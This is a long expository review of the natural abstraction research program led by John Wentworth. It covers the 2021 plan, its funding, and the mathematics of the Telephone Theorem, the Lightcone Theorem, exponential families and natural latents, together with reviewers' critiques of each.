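# The natural abstractions research program: what it set out to do and what it has delivered

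## The hypothesis and the promises made in 2021

The natural abstraction hypothesis is that the physical world has low-dimensional summaries (descriptions that need only a handful of numbers) that a wide variety of minds, including human ones, learn and use as concepts. A tree contains a vast number of molecules, but nearly everything a passer-by could want to know about it is captured by its location, size, species and a few similar facts. If the hypothesis is true, an alien or a machine that had to navigate the same wood would form roughly the same concept of a tree, because no other summary of comparable size predicts as much.

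John Wentworth, an independent researcher, formulated the current version of the hypothesis. He works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people want. In April 2021 he began a funded project to test the hypothesis, and David Lorell joined him later. They define an abstraction as a summary of a system that keeps the information that is relevant far away from the system and drops the rest.

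### The box of gas

Wentworth's standard example is a gas in a closed box, which he was still using in *The Plan* (2025), a yearly post on the state of the work. One mole of gas contains about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Describing each molecule's position and velocity takes six numbers, so a full description of the gas takes about 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers.

Almost all of them soon become useless for prediction. Whenever two molecules collide, any error in an observer's knowledge of their velocities multiplies, which mathematicians call chaos. In pinball, for example, the research group AI Impacts calculates that uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each bounce off a disk, so an error the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces.

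A few quantities remain predictable. Collisions leave the total energy unchanged, no molecules enter or leave, and the box keeps its volume. An observer who knows the energy approximately at the start knows it equally well an hour later. The best available forecast therefore uses energy, particle number and volume, and relies for everything else on the Maxwell–Boltzmann distribution, the standard statistical description of molecular motion given those three quantities.

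This argument applies to any observer. A superintelligence would have better instruments than a human physicist, but its measurements would still have finite precision, and chaos would amplify the remaining error. Wentworth makes the point another way in *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* (an ontology is the set of concepts a mind uses to describe the world). If a rule assigns "yes" or "no" at random to every possible string of a million bits, someone who knows the whole rule and all but 50 of the bits is left with about 10¹⁵ possible strings, whose answers split almost exactly evenly between yes and no. That person has less than a million-billionth of a bit of information about the answer. Nearly all functions behave this way. On this view, shared concepts come from the rare functions that can still be estimated well when a little information is missing, such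 as the energy of a gas.

How quickly chaos makes a gas unpredictable is less settled than the example suggests. *Is a random box of gas predictable after 20 seconds?* describes a mole of argon in a one-metre cube, in which a single atom is moved by one ångström, a ten-billionth of a metre. The questioner thought that a forecaster who knew everything except that displacement could not tell, 20 seconds later, which half of the box held more atoms, since each atom would have collided millions of times. Oliver Habryka, a grant-maker who has evaluated Wentworth's work, expected more than 99.999% accuracy, arguing that so many molecules must leave some structure that stays predictable. Neither side doubts that the energy stays predictable. A sound wave crossing the box shows why the argument can arise, because it takes a while to fade even though it isn't a conserved quantity. So the natural summary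 depends on when the observer looks. The three-number summary is right for an observer who looks late enough, while someone interested in the next millisecond needs a longer list.

A larger gap in the example is that it settles what a good predictor can know about a gas but not how the predictor stores that knowledge. In *Trying to understand John Wentworth's research agenda*, a published dialogue held while Wentworth was applying for a later grant, his interlocutor said that a system could predict the gas perfectly well with a giant precomputed lookup table, no part of which corresponded to temperature. Wentworth agreed and added that the reasons to expect a more orderly internal structure were a separate matter. Two minds may therefore make the same predictions without sharing concepts, and much of the program's later mathematics concerns the conditions under which they do share them.

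### Why it would matter for alignment

Wentworth announced the project in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). His motive was that the inputs to human values are the objects in people's models of the world, such as trees, cars and other people, and that nobody knows how to define those objects in terms of physics. People care about the states of particles only when those states affect such objects. A designer who wants a machine to keep people safe needs some way to pick out "people" inside the machine, but there is no guarantee that any of the internal variables it formed during training means "person".

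If the hypothesis holds, such a variable should exist, and engineers could learn what to look for from a good enough theory of abstraction. They could then state a goal in terms of that variable. This is the idea behind retargeting the search, the program's proposal for aiming an AI's general problem-solving at a concept found inside the AI. In episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Wentworth added that the search for human values would shrink enormously if it could be limited to preferences about large-scale objects, leaving out every preference about quantum fields.

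*My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* describes a deliberately extreme version of the opposite case. Natural abstraction fails, people build goal-seeking machines far more powerful than themselves, and no human concept translates faithfully into the concepts those machines use. The designers would then have no way to express their intended goals to the machines.

On AXRP, Wentworth cited the way small children learn words as a reason to think the hypothesis holds for things less tidy than a gas. There are 2^1,000,000 possible million-bit images, and a classifier labels each one "apple" or "not apple", so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible classifiers. A learner with no prior preference among them would need something like 2^1,000,000 labelled examples to find the right one, but a baby needs only one or two. It therefore seems hard to deny that the baby already favours a small set of candidate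 concepts before anyone says the word. This is weaker evidence that the set comes from the world, because babies also share the same basic brain structure, and a preference built into human brains would explain the same fact without implying anything about machines.

### The mathematics

Five ideas from probability and information theory recur throughout the program's work, and one example can introduce most of them. A bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and flips it twice.

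Two quantities are *conditionally independent* given a third if, once an observer knows the third, learning one of the two doesn't change the probabilities for the other. Before the observer knows which coin is being flipped, one head raises the chance of another to 82%, because the coin is then more likely to be the one that favours heads. Once the observer knows which coin it is, the chance of a second head is 90% or 10%, depending on the coin, whatever the first flip showed. In symbols, P(X, Y | Λ) = P(X | Λ) P(Y | Λ), where X and Y are the flips and Λ is the identity of the coin. Researchers in the program call Λ's role here mediation.

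*Entropy*, H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), measures uncertainty in bits. A flip of the unidentified coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which falls to 0.47 bits once the observer knows which coin it is.

*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one quantity reduces the entropy of another: I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). Learning which coin it is reduces the entropy of a flip by 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Seeing one flip reduces the entropy of the other by 0.32 bits, or by 0 bits if the observer already knows the coin.

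*KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how poorly one probability distribution, Q, approximates another, P: D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/q(x)). Treating the 90% coin as fair gives a divergence of 0.53 bits per flip. Treating the two flips from the bag as unrelated gives 0.32 bits, which equals their mutual information because mutual information is the divergence between the true joint distribution and one that ignores the connection. This makes KL divergence a convenient measure of error. If a summary makes two parts of a system almost independent, the remaining divergence is small, and a theorem can state the error in its conclusion in terms of that divergence.

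A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that screens off one part of a system from everything beyond it, meaning that once the blanket is known, the part gives no further information about what lies beyond. For example, in a row of coins where the first is fair and each later one copies its left-hand neighbour with a 10% chance of error, the second coin is a blanket between the first and the rest of the row. If the second coin shows heads, the third shows heads with probability 90% whatever the first showed. The first coin carries less information about coins further along the row: 0.53 bits about the second, 0.32 about the third and less than 0.01 about the eleventh. Wentworth uses nested blankets to define "far away" without measuring physical distance. A thing is far away if influence has to pass through many blankets to reach it.

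With these tools Wentworth had already defined abstraction in *Public Static* (2020). An abstraction discards information but still correctly answers a set of questions, fixed in advance, about things far away. He points out that if the questions could be chosen afterwards, anyone could keep only those that a given map happens to answer, and every map would be a good abstraction of every territory. In an example from his post *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end without knowing the route through the Bay Area, given only the choice of highway for the middle of the trip and a rough time of arrival.

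Write Xᵢ for the full details of one part of a system and fᵢ(Xᵢ) for its summary. The summaries are abstractions if, for any parts that are all far apart,

P(X₁, …, Xₙ | f₁(X₁), …, fₙ(Xₙ)) = P(X₁ | f₁(X₁)) × … × P(Xₙ | fₙ(Xₙ)).

Given the summaries, the details of distant parts are independent of one another. On a computer chip, for example, the parts are patches of circuitry and the summaries are ones and zeros. The chip treats both 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts as zero, and noise erases the difference between them within a few microns.

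Even a summary nearly as large as the system would satisfy the definition. The empirical part of the claim is that the summary is small. Wentworth's slides for a talk of the same title, on the Topos Institute's website, give a numerical example using singular values, which rank independent patterns of correlation by strength. The values are roughly 598,000, 121, 0.19 and 0.001, and they keep falling. The first pattern is nearly 5,000 times as strong as the second, so one number would capture most of the correlation.

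### The plan of April 2021

*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* divides the hypothesis into three sub-claims and proposes a type of experiment for each.

Abstractability is the claim that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system can hold all the information relevant far away. Wentworth proposed to test this by running a reasonably detailed simulation of something realistic and measuring how many numbers are needed to represent that information. His informal evidence was the existence of science. A sled's speed down a hill might in principle depend on billions of variables, including the phase of the moon, but an experimenter who controls a dozen or so gets the same speed every time. The example is fair, though scientists tend to work on systems where controlling a few variables is enough.

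Human-compatibility is the claim that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The same simulation can test this, by checking whether the far-reaching information corresponds to anything a person would recognise, but the result is harder to score. Wentworth told AXRP that the hypothesis allows for some human concepts that miss the natural boundaries, and that concepts are clusters with fuzzy edges, so a whale can sit at the edge of "fish" and also belong with the mammals. Both allowances are reasonable, but they make it less clear how many mismatches would refute the hypothesis. He also acknowledged that the probabilistic framework could not yet handle the concepts of pure mathematics, such as the algebraist's notion of a group.

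Convergence is the claim that a wide variety of cognitive architectures learn and use approximately the same summaries. The proposed test was to train a predictor or an agent in a simulated environment with known abstractions, then look for those abstractions inside the trained system. Wentworth regarded this sub-claim as the more mathematical one and thought theorems should ideally establish it, but he was not yet sure what the theorems should say. Convergence matters most for alignment, because human-compatible summaries in a simulation would be of little use to a designer whose AI had learned different ones.

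Wentworth planned to start by developing faster algorithms for computing the information that reaches distant parts of a simulation. Doing this by brute force means evaluating integrals over enormous numbers of noise variables, which no computer could do for a realistic system. The new algorithms would need to be accurate enough for a reasonable range of systems. Next, he planned to develop an efficient way to check whether a trained system had learned a particular abstraction. He would then alternate between experiment and theory: train various systems in various environments, see which abstractions they learn, build a model that fits the results, and devise new tests of the model. Along the way, he would prove theorems for some cases and direct the next experiments at the cases they left out, continuing until he had a unified theory.

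The loop was meant to end in what he called the holy grail of the project, an abstraction thermometer that provably learns all the learnable abstractions in a fairly general class of environments and presents them in a standard, legible form. The ultimate test of the hypothesis would be to point the thermometer at the real world and see whether it produced concepts that humans recognise. A procedure that finds "tree" in a mass of data without being given the concept provides much better evidence than a researcher who goes looking for it, since researchers tend to find what they look for.

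The post sets no numerical threshold for how much smaller than the system a summary must be, or for how similar two systems' concepts must be to count as approximately the same. A reader who later reviewed the post on the forum called the project very worthy and asked what would count as success or failure.

### The money and the people

The grant came from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund linked to the effective altruism movement. The fund's *May 2021* report (2021) records $35,000 for Wentworth to develop tools for testing the hypothesis, out of a round of about $1.65 million. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score, one scored it lower and one did not score it. Evan Hubinger, the alignment researcher who wrote up the decision, called the project very exciting and expected it to help explain how AI models work internally. He also wrote that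 he would have backed Wentworth even if this project had not excited him, because researchers with a good record deserve something like tenure. The grant is therefore better evidence that the fund had confidence in Wentworth than that it expected the plan to work.

Wentworth had come to the subject from outside mainstream AI. He told AXRP that he began with two puzzles. Biologists describe the bacterium *E. coli* as gathering information and pursuing goals, but their equations for it contain neither. Financial markets are hard to exploit, much like a rational agent, but no single set of preferences describes them. In both cases he wanted a way to derive a system's model of the world from its low-level dynamics. He had also followed the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early alignment organisation, and attended its summer fellows program in 2019.

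Lorell is Wentworth's co-author on *Natural Latents: Latent Variables Stable Across Ontologies*, the paper that sets out the program's main mathematical result. The *Natural abstractions* entry in the Shallow Review, a directory of AI safety research, lists the two of them along with Paul Colognese and Sam Eisenstat, and gives an estimate of one to ten full-time workers for the whole field. In the dialogue about his research agenda, Wentworth said that close to zero people had usefully built on his technical work and that fewer than half a dozen had found real technical problems in it. So for most of the program's history, very few people have been in a position to catch its mistakes.

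Wentworth committed himself in April 2021 to at least six months of work. He did not undertake to finish within that time, and he presented the later steps as things the project would ideally reach. With that allowance, the plan promised the following:

1. A practical algorithm that takes a reasonably realistic low-level simulation and computes which information about each part is relevant far away.
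2. A test of abstractability: a measurement, in at least one such simulation, of whether that information fits into a summary much smaller than the system.
3. A test of human-compatibility: a check, in at least one such simulation, of whether the computed summaries match concepts that people recognise.
4. An efficient method for determining whether a trained system has learned a given abstraction.
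5. A test of convergence: experiments that train several kinds of system in environments with known abstractions and report which systems learn which abstractions.
6. Theorems that state which kinds of cognitive system will learn which abstractions in which environments, for some cases at first and eventually as a unified theory.
7. The abstraction thermometer: a tool that provably finds all the learnable abstractions in a fairly general class of environments and presents them in a standard form.
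8. The final test: an application of the thermometer to the real world, with a verdict on whether its output consists of human-recognisable concepts.

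## The first theorems, 2021 to 2023

The plan began with an algorithm for computing which information about each part of a simulation is relevant to distant parts. Wentworth had a working version for very simple systems within ten days of announcing the project. Most of the program's mathematics over the next two years came from his attempts to extend the algorithm to more complex systems.

### A method for linear systems

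In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (2021), Wentworth simulated a system of 50,000 variables. He scattered points on a flat surface and connected neighbouring ones, so that most pairs were many links apart, much as most places in physical space are far from each other. Each variable was a weighted sum of some of its neighbours plus random noise. The system was linear, meaning each variable responded in proportion to its inputs, and Gaussian, meaning the noise followed a bell curve. A solid object at room temperature behaves roughly like this, since its parts push and pull on one another elastically while heat jostles them.

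Standard matrix operations can find the abstractions in a world of this kind. Wentworth's program picks two distant neighbourhoods, calculates the covariance between every variable in one and every variable in the other, and breaks the resulting table into independent patterns. The number of patterns with nonzero strength is how many variables a complete summary needs. In his main example, the neighbourhoods held 109 and 129 variables, but he found at most seven patterns that he couldn't dismiss as numerical error, and thought the true number was probably three.

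He then compared the first neighbourhood with a third one elsewhere in the network. The two leading summary variables were almost unchanged, with correlations of about 0.996. This matters more for the hypothesis than the summary's small size, because it means observers in different places would want nearly the same summary.

When Wentworth enlarged the neighbourhood, its outer edge grew but the summary did not. This ruled out the possibility that the summary was simply the edge, which is a Markov blanket and therefore always a complete summary of the interior for anything outside. He also tried networks in which every point is only a few links from every other. There the summaries grew to 10 or 12 variables and agreed less reliably from one destination to another, as one would expect if distance makes summaries small.

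All of this evidence comes from random networks that Wentworth designed. He expected the method to work directly only where noise stays small and nothing is chaotic, which in practice means systems with friction in most of their moving parts. He planned to extend it to other systems by treating them as linear within small regions. He hoped to measure how fast nearby trajectories separate in each region and deduce from those rates which information chaos would destroy.

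By September 2021, when he posted an update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he had abandoned this approach because chaos cannot be recognised from a small region. Suppose a number between 0 and 1 doubles every second, and an observer knows its starting value to within 0.001. After ten seconds the error has grown to about 1, but the number may be anywhere up to about 1,000, so the forecast is still good. Now suppose the number doubles on a circular track of length 1, so that it starts again from zero whenever it passes 1. The same error now covers the entire track, and the forecast is worthless. Within any small region the two systems look identical, because nearby points move apart by a factor of two each second in both. Information is lost only because the number goes around the track, which cannot be seen from within a small region.

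Without the linear approximation, Wentworth had no quick way to learn from experiments, so he went back to what he called "glacially slow theorizing". A reader of the update thought he had given up a middle ground too easily. The reader wrote that plenty of useful systems aren't chaotic, and that linear systems with feedback loops would have been a natural next step. That seems right, although such systems would not have included the gas, the program's central example.

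### The Telephone Theorem

*The Telephone Theorem* (2021), Wentworth's best-known early result, shows that when information in the physical world passes through enough intermediaries, it is in the limit either perfectly conserved or lost. The name comes from the party game Telephone, in which players whisper a message down a line and it is usually unrecognisable by the end.

Let M₀ be the state of an object, such as a toaster, and let M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on be nested Markov blankets around it, such as successive layers of air. Physical influence is local, so any information M₃ contains about the toaster must have passed through M₁ and M₂. The proof has four steps.

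Information about M₀ can only fall from one blanket to the next. Because Mₙ screens off M₀ from everything further out,

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁) ≥ 0.

The term on the right is the information Mₙ adds about M₀ when Mₙ₊₁ is already known, and it is never negative.

If a finite quantity only falls and cannot go below zero, it must approach a limit, so the amount it loses at each step shrinks towards zero.

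Suppose that the loss at some step is exactly zero. Then Mₙ₊₁ screens off M₀ from Mₙ, just as Mₙ screens off M₀ from Mₙ₊₁, and there are two ways to write the joint probability:

P(M₀ | Mₙ) P(Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀, Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) P(Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁).

Cancelling the common factor gives P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for all values of the two blankets that can occur together.

Finally, let fₙ(Mₙ) stand for the whole set of probabilities that an observer of Mₙ would assign to the possible states of M₀. The previous step then becomes

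fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1.

This is a deterministic constraint, a quantity that has the same value when computed from either blanket. It includes all the information Mₙ contains about M₀, since those probabilities are all that an observer could conclude about M₀ from Mₙ. So a step preserves all of that information only if a deterministic constraint carries it.

Wentworth had found the last two steps earlier but set them aside, because he wanted results about noisy systems and the steps seemed to apply only to exact relationships. Two and a half months later, while considering a diagram of nested blankets, he realised that falling mutual information must eventually level off, which is the condition those steps require.

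A two-bit message shows both outcomes. Each player copies one bit with a 10% chance of error and the other bit perfectly. The table shows how much information the latest copy contains about the original.

| Number of copies | Unreliable bit | Reliable bit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.531 bits | 1 bit | 1.531 bits |
| 5 | 0.079 bits | 1 bit | 1.079 bits |
| 10 | 0.008 bits | 1 bit | 1.008 bits |
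| 20 | 0.0001 bits | 1 bit | 1.0001 bits |

The total approaches 1 bit, carried by the constraint that the reliable bit is the same in successive messages. In the box of gas, the blankets are snapshots of the molecules at successive times, and energy, particle number and volume correspond to the reliable bit.

Information can also survive without any exact constraint at a finite distance, which Wentworth called the big loophole. Suppose someone cuts two pieces of string to match the length of an original and throws the original away, then does the same with each new piece, round after round. Suppose also that every cut adds an independent error of 1 cm. After ten rounds a single piece is typically 3.2 cm off, and the error keeps growing. But the average length of all 1,024 pieces is less than 1 cm off, and it stays that way however long the process continues. The averages of successive rounds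 get closer and closer together but are never exactly equal. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that holds only in the limit is an average of this sort, but he had no proof.

Leon Lang's *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise* gives a rigorous proof for variables with finitely many values. It shows that a step conserves information if and only if a deterministic constraint carries it. In March 2023 Lang, Lawrence Chan and Erik Jenner published *Natural abstractions*, a long review of Wentworth's work that extends the proof to continuous variables and to information losses that shrink without ever reaching zero. In this more general setting, the observer's probabilities fₙ(Mₙ) converge to a limit but may change at every step, as they do in the two-bit message. An observer has 55.4% confidence in the value of the unreliable bit after ten copies and 54.3% after eleven.

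Wentworth valued the theorem mainly because it seemed to make computation practical. Finding a deterministic constraint means solving equations, which is much easier than evaluating the brute-force integrals. But the only constraint the proof gives is the observer's full set of probabilities, which is what was too hard to compute. Energy is a far more convenient quantity, but the proof doesn't show how to get from those probabilities to anything like it. Lang made this point in a comment under *The Telephone Theorem*, calling the mathematics "pretty tautological" and saying he had no idea how to find such conserved quantities in general systems.

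He also noticed that the theorem doesn't match the definition of an abstraction, which is a summary of a nearby system for predicting distant things. In the theorem, the thing to predict, M₀, stays fixed while the evidence moves further away. The theorem therefore describes what a distant observer can know about the toaster. It doesn't show that a single summary of the toaster will work for observers in every direction.

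The theorem also places no limit on how much information survives. If every player copies a million-bit file perfectly, the theorem holds and the deterministic constraint is the entire file. Wentworth had cited the theorem as proof that distant parts of a large system interact "only via some relatively low-dimensional summary". Chan, Lang and Jenner objected that the theorem does not show that the summary is low-dimensional. Wentworth agreed that he had been "a bit overexcited" and had made too strong a claim. He had assumed, based on physics, that deterministic constraints would be few in practice, and he now thought this was "arguably not true in general at all". Abstractability, the first of his three sub-claims, is a claim about low dimension, so the theorem does not directly support it.

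The requirement that the information be finite at the start is also more restrictive than it looks. An exact real number has infinitely many digits, so one continuous quantity can contain infinite information about another. In *The problem of infinite information flow*, Bian and Bollt (2025) studied systems in which one variable is an exact function of two others. They proved that, under mild conditions, the information one variable gives about another, once the third is known, is either zero or infinite. Their remedy is to divide the continuous values into discrete cells. The same problem arises for a gas that obeys Newton's laws exactly, because its present state determines its past and no information ever disappears. Energy becomes special only with added noise or limited measurement precision. Wentworth's account of the gas includes noise, as quantum uncertainty amplified by chaos, which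 makes the choice of noise part of the theory.

### Exponential families

Even with a list of conserved quantities, Wentworth needed a practical way to write down the probabilities of everything else. If a piece of a chair consists of 100 patches of wood and each patch has ten possible states, a full table of probabilities has 10¹⁰⁰ entries. Human brains evidently manage with less, and Wentworth looked for a more compact form in statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that already has one for gases. There, the probability of a state depends only on its energy E and the temperature T, and is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where k is a constant.

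Statisticians call distributions of this type *exponential families*. With data x and unknown parameters θ, they have the form

P(x | θ) = h(x) exp(f(θ) · g(x)) / Z(θ),

where g(x) is a short list of features of the data, h(x) is a factor that doesn't depend on the parameters, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The parameters and the data interact only through the product in the exponent. For several independent observations the features simply add up, so the sum contains everything that the data reveal about θ. Statisticians call a summary with this property a *sufficient statistic*. As Dudley (2013), in *Exponential families*, notes, its dimension stays constant as the sample grows. For the bell curve the features are x and x², so two running totals replace a million measurements.

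The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, from the 1930s, is the converse. If a summary of fixed size is sufficient however many independent observations arrive, the distribution must belong to an exponential family. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, gives a rigorous version for countable sets of outcomes. Outside the exponential families, every sufficient statistic must preserve everything about the data except their order, for infinitely many possible samples.

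For the theorem to hold, Denny requires every outcome to be possible under every value of the parameters. Without such a condition, the theorem can fail. For example, if someone draws numbers uniformly at random between zero and an unknown maximum, the largest number so far is a sufficient statistic, but the distribution isn't an exponential family. A reader of Wentworth's work also pointed out that a single real number can encode any list of real numbers by interleaving their digits. The dimension of a summary is therefore meaningful only if the summary has to vary smoothly with the data.

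Wentworth saw a connection to his hypothesis that distant parts of the world are independent given a small summary. But the classical theorem assumes independent, identically distributed observations, and patches of wood in a chair are neither. He spent about two months generalising the theorem to networks in which each variable interacts directly with only a few others.

The proof compares the probability of the data under θ with their probability under a fixed reference value θ₀. The logarithm of this ratio is a sum of many terms, each of which depends on only a few neighbouring variables. If a summary of D numbers determines the whole sum for every θ, the terms must combine by adding D features, which is the exponential form. The only exceptions are terms that touch a small set of variables. If each variable has at most k others in its Markov blanket, this set contains fewer than k²D variables.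 In a circuit built from the simplest logic gates, k is 6, so a ten-number summary of a million gates would allow fewer than 360 exceptional variables.

In September 2021 Wentworth's best guess was that all abstractions have roughly this form, and that the features are the deterministic constraints of the Telephone Theorem, such as the energy of a gas. If so, a program could store an abstraction as a few functions instead of an astronomically large table. He wrote that he felt very close to a program that would take a low-level simulation and return its natural abstractions.

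The generalised theorem assumes that a small summary of the data exists. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published objections to it in March 2023, after questioning Wentworth at length about the mathematics. He argued that this assumption comes close to assuming the conclusion, and that the theorem doesn't address the interesting question of why small summaries are so common.

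Wentworth first answered that a small summary should exist whenever distant things share little information. Soares replied, correctly, that these are separate conditions. The Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, is a counterexample. Even when the only unknown is the centre of the curve, a single number, no sufficient statistic is smaller than the full sorted list of observations. Wentworth conceded that this was "a great big gap in the current theorems" and that he had kept confusing the two conditions.

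### Redundancy and resampling

Nested blankets are an awkward foundation for a theory of concepts, because there are countless ways to draw them and each sequence may have its own constraints. In February 2022 Wentworth proposed a definition that doesn't need them. It defines a natural abstraction as a function of information that a system stores redundantly, so that an observer can recover the information from many different parts. For example, an observer can estimate how fast a gear is turning from the average motion of the atoms in any small patch of it, but can learn the velocity of a particular atom only from that atom.

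To make this precise, Wentworth used *Gibbs sampling*, a procedure from statistics. It starts with the current values of all the variables, X⁰. At each step, one variable's value is erased and a new one is drawn at random from its probabilities given all the others. X^∞ is the result of repeating this indefinitely. Any information about X⁰ that remains in X^∞ must have been present in more than one place, since otherwise a redraw would have erased it. The amount of redundant information is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞).

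For example, suppose a system consists of 100 identical copies of one random bit and 100 other random bits, each independent of everything else. Redrawing a copy always gives the same value, because the other 99 copies determine it, but redrawing an independent bit erases its original value. After every bit has been redrawn, only one of the original 101 bits of information remains.

Wentworth argued that this definition includes the earlier one, because a quantity that the Telephone Theorem identifies has the same value on every sufficiently distant blanket, so redrawing a single variable cannot change it. Chan, Lang and Jenner found the argument plausible but not yet a proof, partly because nobody had specified in what sense the resampling process converges. They also described a system in which every variable appears exactly twice, so all its information counts as redundant although none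 is widely shared. Excluding such cases requires redrawing several variables at a time, and the theory has no principled way to choose how many.

Wentworth also hoped to use resampling to connect abstractions with exponential families. The generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem would apply if the redundant information were small and if the variables in X^∞, given X⁰, still interacted only with a few neighbours. In 2022 he thought he had proved the second condition, but the proof was wrong. The compact representation of 2021 therefore remained a conjecture, and he told the three reviewers that there was an 80% chance that the claim about exponential families was false.

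Soares's more basic complaint about resampling was that its central theorem applies only to infinitely many variables. He had wanted to understand concepts such as "window", which have only finitely many instances. Under the theorem, given the redundant information, whatever one knows about the system becomes less and less informative about variables further along an endless sequence of distinct variables drawn from it. Soares constructed an example in which the information in the infinite system was not the limit of the information in larger and larger finite ones.

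If someone draws one of the two coins from the bag and flips it forever, the overall proportion of heads, 90% or 10%, identifies the coin. No number of single redraws can change that proportion, so one bit is redundant. With only 100 flips, however, every pattern of heads and tails is possible, so the resampling process will eventually move from about 90 heads to about 10 and lose all information about which coin was drawn. By the definition, the redundant information is exactly zero, as it is for any finite number of flips.

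But with 100 flips that wandering takes more than 10²³ redraws on average. The coin's identity is preserved for any practical purpose, and a sensible finite theory would count information that lasts a very long time. Soares, too, thought someone could probably repair the theorem, and he wanted to see it done. He objected that physicists normally use equations that work for finite systems and may fail at infinity, whereas Wentworth's theorem applied only at infinity.

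Chan, Lang and Jenner made the same objection to the Telephone Theorem. The speed of a gear matters to someone a few feet away, but noise erases that information before it reaches another galaxy. A theory that covers only information that survives over infinite distance would therefore leave out the gear's speed, along with nearly everything else that people have words for. Wentworth agreed entirely and replied that finite approximations had been one of his main concerns for the previous couple of months. He had kept his proofs informal partly because he didn't yet know the right way to handle approximation. He also admitted that the finite case had proved harder than he expected when he wrote most of the posts under review.

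### The Lightcone Theorem

Two months later he had the Lightcone Theorem, a result that holds exactly at finite distances. The *Natural Abstraction* index on LessWrong, the forum where most of this work appeared, dates it to 15 May 2023. The theorem also concerns the resampling process, but after a finite number of rounds, T. Each round may redraw several variables, as long as no two of them are neighbours. If the process starts from a typical state of the system, X⁰, and reaches Xᵀ after T rounds, then any regions of Xᵀ that are at least 2T links apart are independent of one another given X⁰.

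Wentworth proved this with a sequence of diagrams, but a reader suggested a shorter argument, and he agreed that it probably works. A redrawn variable depends only on its immediate neighbours and a fresh random draw, so influence travels at most one link per round. After T rounds, a random draw can have affected only variables fewer than T links away, so no single draw can have affected two regions that are 2T links apart. Those regions are therefore independent given X⁰. In a row of coins after five rounds, coins ten places apart are independent given the starting row.

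Wentworth was surprised that the result is exact. He wrote that a year earlier he would have expected it to hold approximately for large T and would have ruled out an exact version for finite T. Some readers were surprised for the opposite reason, because they thought the theorem only lets an observer discard information that could never have mattered. Wentworth granted that the theorem is obvious in hindsight, but he pointed out that the resampling process destroys much information that could have mattered, and he wanted to discard that information too.

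The theorem gives no method for doing so. X⁰ is a complete state of the system, with as many variables as the system, so it achieves independence without summarising anything. Wentworth defined a reduced version that keeps only the information in X⁰ about the final state. This is the smallest exact summary, but it may be far larger than a good approximate one, and he had no efficient way to store it. The choice of T also involves a trade-off. After a few rounds, hardly any information has been lost, so the summary must still contain nearly everything. After many rounds, more has been lost, but the theorem applies only to regions that are very far apart, and in a row of 100 coins it has no content once T reaches 50.

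Wentworth called the steps beyond the theorem speculative. One idea was to analyse the resampling process and keep only the patterns that fade most slowly, but this fitted badly with measures of information, because logarithms become enormous when probabilities are close to zero. Another was to divide the system into large, well-separated regions and ignore the gaps between them, which he described as extremely sketchy. He hoped that different ways of drawing the regions would give approximately the same summary, but he had not shown this. The day after he published the theorem, he offered $500 for solving a problem about sending information through insensitive functions.

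### The choice of variables and the form of concepts

Each of these results assumes that the world has already been divided into variables, and Chan, Lang and Jenner showed that the choice of variables can change how much information is redundant. If the positions of two particles are correlated, they contain redundant information, because either position helps to predict the other. But the same pair can be described by its centre of mass and separation, which may be unrelated. If the positions follow bell curves of equal width with a correlation of 0.9, they share 1.2 bits of information, while the centre of mass and the separation share none.

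Wentworth replied that physics provides a strongly preferred division, since interactions are local. A description could mix five widely separated patches of space into one variable, but no creature would sense the world that way. One of the reviewers objected that a centre of mass mixes together all the particles in an object and is still a perfectly reasonable variable. A physicist in the discussion reported that researchers in quantum mechanics face a similar problem and have also turned to locality to solve it. This is encouraging for Wentworth's approach, but the approach would have to allow for the centre of mass, which is non-local and one of the most useful abstractions in physics.

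The reviewers' remaining objection was that information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another, but not how much work it takes to extract that information. Cryptographers use scrambling functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A scrambled message contains all the information in the original, so the two are equivalent by the measures in these theorems. A mind that stored every concept in scrambled form would count as sharing those concepts with people, but an engineer who examined it would recognise none of them. This may be the most serious of the gaps for alignment, because the engineer has to find the concept as well as know that it is there. Wentworth agreed with this objection too, and wrote that the representation of abstractions had been his main subject for the past month and would probably remain so for the near future.

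## Natural latents: the main mathematical result

Later in 2023, Wentworth and Lorell simplified the theory by basing it on the natural latent. Its definition needs only two parts of a system and, unlike most of the earlier theorems, explicitly allows for error. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses it to study translation between two minds that make the same predictions but may use quite different concepts to make them. The paper gives conditions under which a concept in one mind is guaranteed to be a function of the concepts in the other.

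### The two conditions

*Natural Latents: The Concepts*, an introduction for non-specialists, begins with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She makes a copy, erases the purple lines from it and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. Carol has watched Alice draw and wants to predict Bob's picture. She should remember only the green lines, because they are all that the two pictures have in common.

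Once Carol knows the green lines, nothing else in Alice's picture helps her predict Bob's. Anyone can also identify the green lines from either picture alone. The definition of a natural latent generalises these two facts. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system, and let Λ be a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that a model includes to explain how the parts are related.

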